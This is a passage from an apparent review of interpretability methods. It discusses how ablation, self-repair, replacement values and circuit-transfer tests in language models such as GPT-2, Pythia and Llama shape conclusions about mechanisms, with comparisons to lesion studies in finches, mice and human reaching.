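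Further training is the nearest counterpart of recovery. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) trained language models to recognize the names of people, places and organizations, removed neurons that represented important concepts, and trained the models again. Performance returned within a few epochs, or passes through the training data, and neurons came to represent a mixture of old and new concepts. This shows that the models could replace the lost neurons, but they did so by practicing the task, whereas the rats' recovery was informative because they had not practiced.

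A researcher can also block a component from the start of training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) held chosen activity fixed while a small network trained, in order to study induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When the researchers suppressed one such head throughout training, the network learned the task with other heads in the same layer. So the task did not require that particular head, even if ablating it in a finished network would have done damage.

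Retraining experiments need a control, because components change function during training anyway. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified induction heads separately at many points in the training of three models. The heads in the circuit when it first formed and those in it at the end overlapped by only about a third. In one model, OLMoE, the two heads most selective for induction at first had lost nearly all of that selectivity by the end. If a researcher ablates a head, trains the model further and finds another head performing the same function, that change might have happened without the ablation. Training an undamaged copy on the same text for just as long would show whether it does.

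To match the rat experiment, the further training would also have to exclude the task. That is difficult for IOI, because ordinary text is full of repeated names. Letting each later component adjust only its overall sensitivity, while the network's learned weights stay fixed, would be closer to what seems to happen in HVC. If performance then recovered, the ablated component was probably permissive.

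### Self-repair in language models

A network's reaction to an ablation can also hide damage. Suppose component A adds 3 to the right answer's score, and component B adds 2, but only when A is missing. With both in place, the score is 3. Removing A lowers the score by only 1, because B then adds 2. Removing B alone doesn't change the score, and removing both lowers it by 3. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would credit A with only 1 of the 3 points it contributes and leave B out of the circuit.

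*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found a similar pattern in four heads of a trained transformer. The model's accuracy on a test task was 84.3 percent. Zero-ablating one head lowered it to between 59.6 and 83.1 percent, depending on the head. Ablating all four lowered it to 15.1 percent, a drop almost twice the sum of the four separate drops. Ablating four other heads in the same layer did not lower accuracy.

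Wang and colleagues described backup heads in the IOI circuit in 2022. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behavior in Chinchilla 7B, a larger model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to an answer's logit with all other layers held constant. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the others respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer could also break later ones and so make the total effect larger. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent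 of what the ablation removed from the logit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as the difference between the actual change in the right answer's logit and the change expected from the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head. In one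 small model, they listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each token, and no neuron made the list on more than 16 percent of tokens. They judged that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

More recent work has measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to IOI in GPT-2 Small and removed its three name mover heads. On their sentences, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would have lowered the logit difference by about three times as much.

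Gong and colleagues also devised a method for finding unidentified backups. They measure the effect of ablating each head twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. The ranking found the backups only when the researchers removed the name movers. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, a backup ranked above another head just 40 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The method was much less successful at predicting which heads carry out repair in other mechanisms, where its scores agreed with direct measurements in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

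### Dormant backups and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda describe a simpler possible explanation for apparent repair, which they call anti-erasure. A later component may routinely cancel part of what an earlier one contributes. When the earlier component is removed, there is nothing left to cancel, so the removal has a smaller effect than expected even though no other component has taken over its function. The word "repair" can therefore be misleading, because it suggests that later components respond to a loss.

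Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, instead of just deleting it, and measured how other parts of the network responded. If a backup switched on only when it was needed, it would stay flat at first and then jump. Most of the responses followed a straight line:

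E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is what the later part contributes to the right answer, and λ is the strength of the signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favors neither answer, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer. The term "own" is what the part contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the signal. If γ is negative, the contribution grows as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the part a counterweight. Of the 81 parts they could test, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well.

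Other evidence suggests that cancellation is common in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. When they made a layer's output stronger or weaker, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layers remove the unsuitable ones, but they have not tested this idea. This pattern also cannot explain the IOI backups, because GPT-2 is one of the two families that lack it.

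The example in the table shows why it matters which explanation is right. A again adds 3 to the right answer's score. In one network, backup B adds 2 only when A is completely missing. In the other, counterweight N subtracts two thirds of whatever A adds.

| Experiment | Network with backup B | Network with counterweight N |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score 3 | Score 1 |
| Remove A | Score 2, a loss of 1 | Score 0, a loss of 1 |
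| Remove only B or N | Score 3, no change | Score 3, a gain of 2 |
| Remove A together with B or N | Score 0, a loss of 3 | Score 0, a loss of 1 |
| Halve A's output | Score 1.5, a loss of 1.5 | Score 0.5, a loss of 0.5 |
| Remove A, hold B or N at its normal output | Score 0, a loss of 3 | Score −2, a loss of 3 |

Removing A alone gives the same loss in both networks, so standard ablation cannot distinguish them. Holding the other component at its normal output recovers A's own contribution of 3 in both, but does not show what kind of reaction this blocked. The researcher needs one of the three experiments in between to identify the reaction.

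Real components need not fit either type exactly. The IOI backups already added 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, so they were not fully dormant. Their response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, as one would expect if it were gradual. Of the ten IOI heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test, seven followed their straight line, all of them counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from a single task, and from parts they selected because those parts promoted or suppressed words related to truth. This evidence supports the view that much self-repair is already present in the intact model, but it hardly supports a single explanation for all self-repair.

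### How the replacement value changes the result

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a substitute, and the choice of substitute can determine the result. Suppose component C outputs 5 on every input, and component D works only if it receives 5 from C. Zero ablation of C replaces the 5 with 0, so D fails and the network can no longer do the task. Mean ablation and resample ablation both replace 5 with 5, so they change nothing.

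Both results are correct. Mean ablation shows that C cannot help to choose between "Mary" and "John", because it carries no information about the input. Zero ablation shows that D cannot work without C. In Otchy and colleagues' terms, C is permissive. A researcher who used only zero ablation might conclude that C helps identify the indirect object, and one who used only mean ablation would publish a circuit that fails if someone rebuilds it without C. Mean ablation can also make a component seem more important than it is. If a component always outputs either 0 or 10, its average is 5, and replacing its output with 5 may disrupt later components because they never receive that value in normal use.

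*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, defends zero ablation, which removes a head's whole output, as a reasonable way to measure how much benchmark performance depends on having certain heads at all. It accepts that mean ablation, or substituting a value from a contrasting prompt, is often better for reconstructing a minimal circuit on tightly controlled prompts.

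Zero ablation also has a less obvious side effect through normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the ablated head contributed 0.5. Without rescaling, the ablation would lower the logit to 9.5. If the rest is scaled up by 2 percent, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does. If the rest is scaled up by 6 percent, the logit is 10.07, higher than before the ablation.

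Rushing and Nanda observed such increases. In a small model, zero-ablating a helpful head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the right answer's score, and only normalization could have been responsible. They roughly estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The share varies by experiment, and in the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to normalization. Researchers can remove the problem by keeping the divisor at its value from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues did this, their method picked out the IOI backups even more clearly, so normalization had not created them.

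Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. For a neuron whose output differs between a true statement and its false counterpart, they calculate the signal strength that any replacement value v produces:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's outputs on the two statements, and Δ is its output on the counterpart minus its output on the statement being tested. Suppose the neuron outputs 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. On the true statement, Δ is 2 − 6 = −4, and zero ablation gives λ = 2(4 − 0) / −4 = −2. The researcher meant to remove the signal but reversed it and doubled its strength. On the false statement, Δ is +4 and λ is +2, so the same ablation doubles the signal in its normal direction. Both times, the ablation pushes the model toward "false". Replacing the output with 4 would give λ = 0 on both statements, which removes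 the signal.

Mean ablation comes close to this on average, but not for every pair of statements. If the neuron outputs 4.2 and 3.8 on a pair and its average over the dataset is 4.5, mean ablation on the true statement gives λ = 2(4 − 4.5) / −0.4 = 2.5. What "ablating" does to the neuron may therefore differ greatly between two laboratories, or between two statements in the same laboratory.

### Causal relevance and causal role

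Hu and colleagues cite both the zebra finches and self-repair as reasons to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Silencing Nif changed the song, so Nif was causally relevant to it at that moment. But the result did not show what operation Nif performs, and a researcher who concluded from it that Nif stores the song would have been wrong. Self-repair can lead to the opposite mistake, because a head may do important work and still appear almost irrelevant when it is removed. In both cases, the measured change combines what the part does with how the rest of the system responds.

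This distinction is one of several principles in their paper. Researchers should ask how far a finding depends on how they measured it, as the different kinds of ablation illustrate. They should also distinguish information that a system contains from information that it uses. In the human visual system, for instance, researchers can read the category of an object from activity in many areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Once researchers know the parts' roles, they should work out how the parts depend on one another. They should then check which findings hold under other conditions, such as in networks trained from a different random start, and reconsider whether they chose the right kind of part to study.

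Hu and colleagues illustrate the dependence between parts with an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make. Activity in an area on each side of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered quickly afterward. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Apparently, each side could keep the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side at a time would have understated how much the plan depended on the two together, just as the single ablations in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* understated the joint importance of the four heads.

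Researchers can most directly separate a part's own role from the reaction of the rest of a language model by ablating the part while holding later components at their normal outputs. But this measures only the part's direct effect on the output. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit work by passing a signal to S-inhibition heads, so they will seem to do nothing if the researcher holds all later components fixed. The researcher then has to hold only the suspected backups fixed and let the components through which the part is supposed to work respond normally. That requires a hypothesis about the path, which is why Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the proposed operation first.

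Another test is to replace the part's signal with a different meaningful signal. An instructive part should be able to redirect a behavior, whereas a permissive part can only allow it or break it. If a name mover head copies the name it attends to, replacing its output with the one it produces on a sentence about Alice should raise the score of "Alice". If the score of "Mary" falls but no other particular name gains, the head may only have been keeping later components working. Anthropic's researchers had this kind of evidence when they replaced Texas features with California features and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". Ölveczky's team had no comparable way to give a finch's HVC the input for another song.

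## Whether one task has one mechanism

Researchers who ablate a component usually average its effect over hundreds of sentences, and so assume that the network handles them all in the same way. Many neuroscientists similarly assumed that people adapt their movements through a single process, until behavioral experiments distinguished several.

### Several ways of learning to reach

In a common experiment, a person moves a cursor toward a target on a screen, and the experimenter makes the cursor veer off at an angle. With practice, the person learns to compensate. Krakauer and colleagues recount that Marr, before he developed his three levels, expected the circuitry of the cerebellum to reveal how people learn from such errors. Later researchers made considerable progress on how the cerebellum learns from errors. But people doing this task also learn from rewards and use deliberate strategies,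 and the combined result can look like learning from errors alone.

*Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* describes how Mazzoni and Krakauer separated two of the processes. They told participants that the cursor would go 45 degrees counterclockwise of where they aimed, and the participants countered this by aiming 45 degrees clockwise of the target. Their error fell almost to zero, then grew again as they kept practicing. Their movements shifted by as much as those of a control group that did not use the strategy.

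This happened because there are two kinds of error. *Interactions between sensory prediction error and task error during implicit motor learning* distinguishes task error, which is missing the target, from sensory prediction error, which is seeing the cursor go somewhere other than expected. Suppose a participant aims 45 degrees clockwise and the cursor lands on the target. There is no task error, so the strategy needs no correction. But the cursor is still 45 degrees away from where the hand went, so an automatic process shifts later movements further clockwise. Once it has shifted them by 10 degrees, the cursor misses the target by 10 degrees. Researchers think the strategy relies more on the prefrontal cortex and the automatic process more on the cerebellum.

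Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, tested whether the automatic process would replace the strategy with enough practice, but the automatic process still leveled off over five days of training. The automatic part may also involve more than one process. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* delayed the feedback, which prevents the usual recalibration, and told participants to aim straight at the target. The participants still showed 10 to 14 degrees of learning, which the paper attributes to an unconscious change in where they aimed.

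The contribution of each process depends on the instructions and feedback, so the cerebellum could seem more or less important in a lesion study depending on what the experimenter told the participants. To discover this, the researchers needed a situation in which the processes had conflicting effects on behavior. Recording more neurons would not have revealed it.

Owls and gerbils use different algorithms for the same problem, but here a single person uses several at once. This differs from degeneracy, in which structurally different parts produce the same behavior, possibly by the same algorithm. A language model could have two algorithms for one task, or one algorithm that several sets of parts can each carry out. Researchers may find more than one circuit in either case, but they need more than one explanation only if the model has two algorithms.

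### One circuit for two tasks

The usual way of finding circuits averages over all the examples, so it is badly suited to detecting a second algorithm. To see what happens when the examples have little in common, Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding, a task that requires tracking what belongs with what, for example that the coin is in box A and the ring is in box B. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and kept the 5 percent of edges with the highest scores.

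| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit explains the other task, yet the circuit from the mixture is faithful to both. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both of the separate circuits, 15 percent only in the one for addition, 55 percent only in the one for entity binding, and 2 percent in neither. A researcher who saw only the two high scores in the last row might conclude that the model uses the same mechanism to add numbers and keep track of boxes.

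The pattern held for all ten combinations of tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tested with their main method. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences of names scored −0.47 on IOI, while a circuit found on an equal mix of examples from the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. When IOI made up only 30 percent of the examples, the mixed circuit still had 88 percent of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone.

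Mixing does not always have this effect. With a cruder method of scoring edges, the effect appeared in seven of nine combinations. One exception was addition with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms without any sign of this in its score.

### Variants of the same task

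No researcher would call addition and entity binding one task. To find out whether the same thing happens under a single label, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They added a third person to IOI sentences, for example, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests, measuring how faithful the circuit from one variant was on another. For a transfer from variant i to variant j, they calculated:

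shortfall = f(circuit j on variant j) − f(circuit i on variant j)

Both circuits are tested on the same prompts, so a variant does not produce a shortfall just because it is harder. A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts alone, typically about 0.06. The comparison covered only variants that differed in one respect, in models that could do the task reasonably well, which left 136 pairs.

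| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them, one in each of the three models, compare IOI sentences that use names with ones that use letters. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, where the letters' own circuit scored 0.83. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, where the names' own circuit scored 0.73. A real difference is plausible here, because every letter follows the word "Person" and the prompt also ends in "Person". The model could find earlier occurrences of that word and attend to what came next, which it can't do in the same way with "Mary" and "John".

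One-way transfer is harder to interpret. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall the contents of the last of eight boxes, the circuit for the first box scored 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. But when the model had to recall the contents of the first box, the last box's circuit did at least as well as the first box's own. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

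### Grouping the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose adding a step before circuit discovery. They score every edge separately for each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total score, and group examples whose sets are similar. They then use an existing method to find one circuit for each group. The algorithm does not use information about which task or variant an example came from.

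When the mixture contained different tasks, every group in all three models contained examples of only one task, and each circuit was generally faithful to its own task and not to the others. When Rai and colleagues instead split the GPT-2 examples at random, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks.

Results within a single task were mixed. For all seven pairs of variants where transfer failed in both directions, the algorithm put the two variants into different groups. But the groups' circuits covered clearly different variants in only four of those pairs, with a weaker pattern in a fifth. Random splits showed a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs where transfer worked in one or both directions, the algorithm's grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

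In the within-task test, Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm a considerable advantage by specifying the number of groups. Without that number, it typically split two or three variants into ten groups. The method can therefore suggest where a task might divide, but it cannot yet determine how many mechanisms there are. It also groups examples by the edges they seem to use, and different edges do not always have different functions.

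### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether one task has one mechanism by varying word frequency, which should not affect the rule the model has to follow. Their prompts contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the same five words again, so the correct continuation was the target. For four sets of prompts, they drew words from different bands of frequency in the models' training data and matched word length across the bands. For a fifth set, they sampled words in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times per set on five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

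The circuits looked specialized when judged by their edges. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger than those for common words. In the largest model, only 15 percent of the edges that ACDC selected for any of the five sets of prompts were selected for all five.

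The functional tests gave a different picture. The researchers started with the edges shared by all five sets, then added the edges found for only one set. If those extra edges handled rare words, for instance, they should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this as follows:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other sets / gain on the edges' own set

In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own set and by 0.733 on the others, which gives an efficiency of 0.97. Efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

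The shared core also shows why looking for edges common to all circuits can be misleading. Edges present in all five sets recovered only 14 to 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy, and the share was lowest in the largest model. Edges present in at least three sets recovered at least 99 percent in every model above 70 million parameters. If a network has several routes for the same information, ACDC may keep different ones each time. Requiring an edge to appear every time then removes routes the computation needs.

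Much of the variation occurred even when word frequency stayed the same. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges recurred in all three runs on the same frequency band, although the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test prompts. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a single run which differences are stable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the model's activity at the last word with activity from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This shows that these models represent the answer in compatible ways across bands. It is weaker evidence about how they find the answer, because the replacement worked best late in the network, where the activity may already contain the result.

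### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Similar results on every band would mean little if the tests could not detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicated whether to copy an earlier token or to ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules.

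Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked that the two rules depended on different parts of each model. Disabling the attention heads after the first layer should harm only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks after the first layer should harm only the memorized answers. Six of the seven models passed this check, and the researchers' tests then detected the difference in all six. On average, circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21 percent. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (average transfer efficiency was −0.06).

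This control makes the word-frequency result much more convincing, but the tests could still miss two mechanisms in a large pretrained model, where they are unlikely to be so neatly separated.

A circuit's test score also depends on which connections researchers keep. A component usually sends its output to many later components, and ACDC may select only one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps the selected connection and ablates the others. A source-level test keeps all the component's outgoing connections as long as ACDC selected at least one. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five sets had an accuracy of 0.12 in the edge-level test but scored 0.85 higher in the source-level test. The difference in the other models was at least 0.22. A source-level test can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect, even when important connections are missing.

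The main study covers one model family and one unusual task. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the core tests on subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. The edges specific to a band again transferred broadly, with an efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99, but the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

The edges in the study connect whole components and cover all positions in the prompt together. Two bands could therefore use the same edge at different words, or different features inside the same component, and the transfer test might not detect it. The test could also miss very small advantages. It did find a slight advantage for each band's own edges, 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, but this disappeared under zero ablation. The smallest model could barely do the task with rare words, so its results are less reliable.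 The model did process rare words somewhat differently, because its prediction settled on the answer in later layers. The difference seems to be in the timing rather than in the rule, and its cause is unknown.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Rai and colleagues also found that repeated sequences, the task most similar to the Pythia experiment, transferred in both directions every time. The transfer failures they found came from changes that, unlike making a word rarer, could plausibly require different steps, such as asking about a different position in a list.

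Their data also support the view that differences in structure are weak evidence. They measured overlap as the share of edges in either circuit that appear in both. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither, so overlap did not distinguish the first two groups. Even circuits found on two halves of the same variant's examples overlapped by only 0.58. A researcher could not have reliably predicted the results of the transfer tests from these numbers.

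Transfer tests are stronger because they measure whether the missing edges matter, but the circuits they compare may poorly represent the underlying mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92 percent accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. The difference therefore may not be evidence of one-way transfer between two mechanisms.

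Size cannot explain the one-way transfers in the other study in the same way, because Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of edges. But circuits of equal size can differ in quality. In GPT-2, the circuit found using IOI sentences that mention the giver first scored 0.85 on both those sentences and passive ones. The circuit found using passive sentences scored only 0.52 on passive sentences and 0.72 on giver-first ones. This counts as one-way transfer because the passive circuit did worse on giver-first sentences than their own circuit did. A simpler interpretation than two mechanisms is that the search found a better circuit for both kinds of sentence when it used the giver-first ones.

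### Pruning to a fixed size

Limiting circuits to a fixed size could also make each circuit fail on the other's variant, even if the model handles both variants in the same way. Suppose the model uses one mechanism with eight edges for variants A and B. Six edges matter equally for both, the seventh matters more for A, and the eighth matters more for B. If the researcher keeps only seven edges, circuit A will contain the seventh and circuit B the eighth. Each will do worse on the other variant, but this difference would disappear if the researcher kept all eight edges.

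In the mixture experiment, a circuit with 5 percent of the edges could be faithful to addition and entity binding together, which suggests that the limit on edges sometimes left room for much of two mechanisms. If GPT-2 used exactly the same mechanism for sentences with names and sentences with letters, it would be surprising for each circuit to omit so much that the other needed. Pruning therefore does not explain the largest failures very well.

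That explanation is more plausible for the small shortfalls. Three of the seven pairs failed narrowly in one direction. With two positions in Qwen's list of boxes, for example, the shortfall was 0.059 and the threshold was 0.053. Rai and colleagues kept the circuit fixed when they calculated the threshold, so it accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Finding the circuit again on new examples of the same variant might also change its score. A better threshold would include this variation, as the repeated runs on the Pythia models did.

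Repeating the transfer test at several circuit sizes would also help. At 100 percent of the edges, every circuit is the whole model and all differences disappear, so the test should measure how quickly they shrink as edges are added. If adding a few edges to both circuits removes the shortfall, pruning probably caused it. If the shortfall remains until the circuits are large enough to include most of each other, separate mechanisms become more likely. Rai and colleagues tested many sizes and found that the most affected variant differed from model to model, but their count of 136 pairs uses only the 5 percent limit.

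### Different signals through the same heads

Transfer tests can also miss a difference if two mechanisms use the same components. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such cases by finding a separate circuit for every IOI prompt and examining what passes along its edges. Their method, ACC++, starts from a word to which a head attends strongly. The head gives each earlier word a score, which they write as a sum over many channels:

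score = Σ strength × (match with the current word) × (match with the earlier word)

Each channel responds to a different pattern in the two words' residual streams. The method splits each stream into the contributions of earlier components and removes the most influential ones, channel by channel, until the head no longer attends strongly to that word. The removed contributions are the signals that directed the head's attention. The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupt prompts, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to contrast.

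The circuits for individual prompts fell into clear families. In GPT-2, the families depended mostly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads in different families received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the sentences, the model used many of the same components across four languages, but the signals were often specific to a language. Comparing the heads or edges of two circuits may therefore not be enough to tell whether they work the same way.

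An AI system wrote short descriptions of the signals, and these passed a statistical test for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues also removed some of the signals, which often affected the model's performance on IOI. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether the circuits from one family also work on another.

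The results of Rai and colleagues offer a partial test, because they varied the order of the names. When they grouped GPT-2's examples, most prompts with the same order landed in the same group. In the two larger models, both orders shared a group. In transfer tests on GPT-2, the circuit for giver-first sentences scored 0.55 on the opposite order, close to the 0.59 of that order's own circuit. The opposite order's circuit scored only 0.52 on giver-first sentences, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. Measuring each edge by direct ablation also gave one-way transfer. These results do not show two fully separate mechanisms. Giver-first sentences may need an extra step, or they may produce a more complete circuit.

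### More than one valid explanation

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. As Bayat Makou and colleagues summarize the results, many circuits reproduced a network's behavior without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When the researchers began with an algorithm and searched for it inside the network, several algorithms passed. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

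Two algorithms can be hard to tell apart even when they compute a simple function. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B is true, but not both" or as "A is true and B is false, or B is true and A is false". The two formulas always give the same answer, so only their intermediate steps can distinguish them. If a researcher can match the network's internal activity to either set of steps, the usual tests give no reason to prefer one.

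The Pythia results suggest that at least part of this problem extends to language models with more than a billion parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding many circuits. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally valid, or the model may contain independent routes that can each produce the behavior. Their evidence supports the first two, but they say they have not demonstrated the third, which would be degeneracy in the model. As with self-repair, damage to one route would not necessarily stop the behavior. To demonstrate degeneracy, researchers would have to ablate several circuits separately and together.

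Counting circuits is a poor way to count mechanisms. It is more reliable to compare two sets of examples and test whether the same interventions affect both in the same way.

### When to split a task

The strongest evidence for splitting a task would be a double dissociation, a pattern long familiar to neuropsychologists. Damage to one part harms the first ability but not the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. The small transformers with two rules showed this pattern, but Rai and colleagues did not test for it in their variants. For the IOI sentences, a researcher could ablate the edges found only in the circuit for names, then those found only in the circuit for letters, and measure performance on both kinds of sentence each time.

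| Experiment | Expected if there is one mechanism | Expected if there are two |
|---|---|---|
| Find the circuit again on new examples of the same kind | Transfer between the two runs succeeds | The same, so this only sets a baseline |
| Transfer between the two kinds of example, with larger and larger circuits | Any shortfall soon falls to the baseline | The shortfall persists in both directions |
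| Ablate the parts found only for one kind | Both kinds suffer about equally, or neither does | Mainly that kind suffers |
| Copy an intermediate result from one kind to the other | The output changes accordingly | The output does not change as predicted |

None of these experiments is decisive alone. For example, backup components can hide the damage from an ablation, and two mechanisms may share an intermediate result. But if the experiments all indicated separate mechanisms, using one label for both kinds of example would be hard to defend. On current evidence, there is no reason to divide copying by word frequency. The case for separating IOI with names from IOI with letters is stronger, because transfer between them failed in both directions in three models.

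Behavioral tests can also help if the suspected mechanisms would produce different answers. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses IOI sentences in which the right name appears two or three times. When it appears three times, a model that suppresses the most frequent name should choose the wrong person. If the model still answers correctly, it must be using another mechanism, at least on those sentences.

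Examples of entity binding may not divide into groups. In Qwen, neighboring positions in the list had similar circuits, and both overlap and transfer declined gradually as the positions moved further apart, so there is no obvious boundary between groups. Rai and colleagues cite an earlier study that found three interacting mechanisms for this task. If a model uses all three on every prompt and only their proportions change, sorting the prompts will not separate them. The reaching experiments had the same problem, because the strategy and the automatic process contributed to the same movement. Mazzoni and Krakauer separated them by creating a situation in which one process undid the effect of the other. Similarly, a researcher could look for prompts on which the three mechanisms favor different boxes.

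## Whether a task's circuit belongs to that task

Even if a model handles every example of a task the same way, the parts it uses may also serve many other tasks. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistor" looked specialized only because they had tried so few games. The phrase "the IOI circuit" suggests specificity, meaning that removing the circuit harms IOI more than it harms other tasks.

### From one dissociation to two

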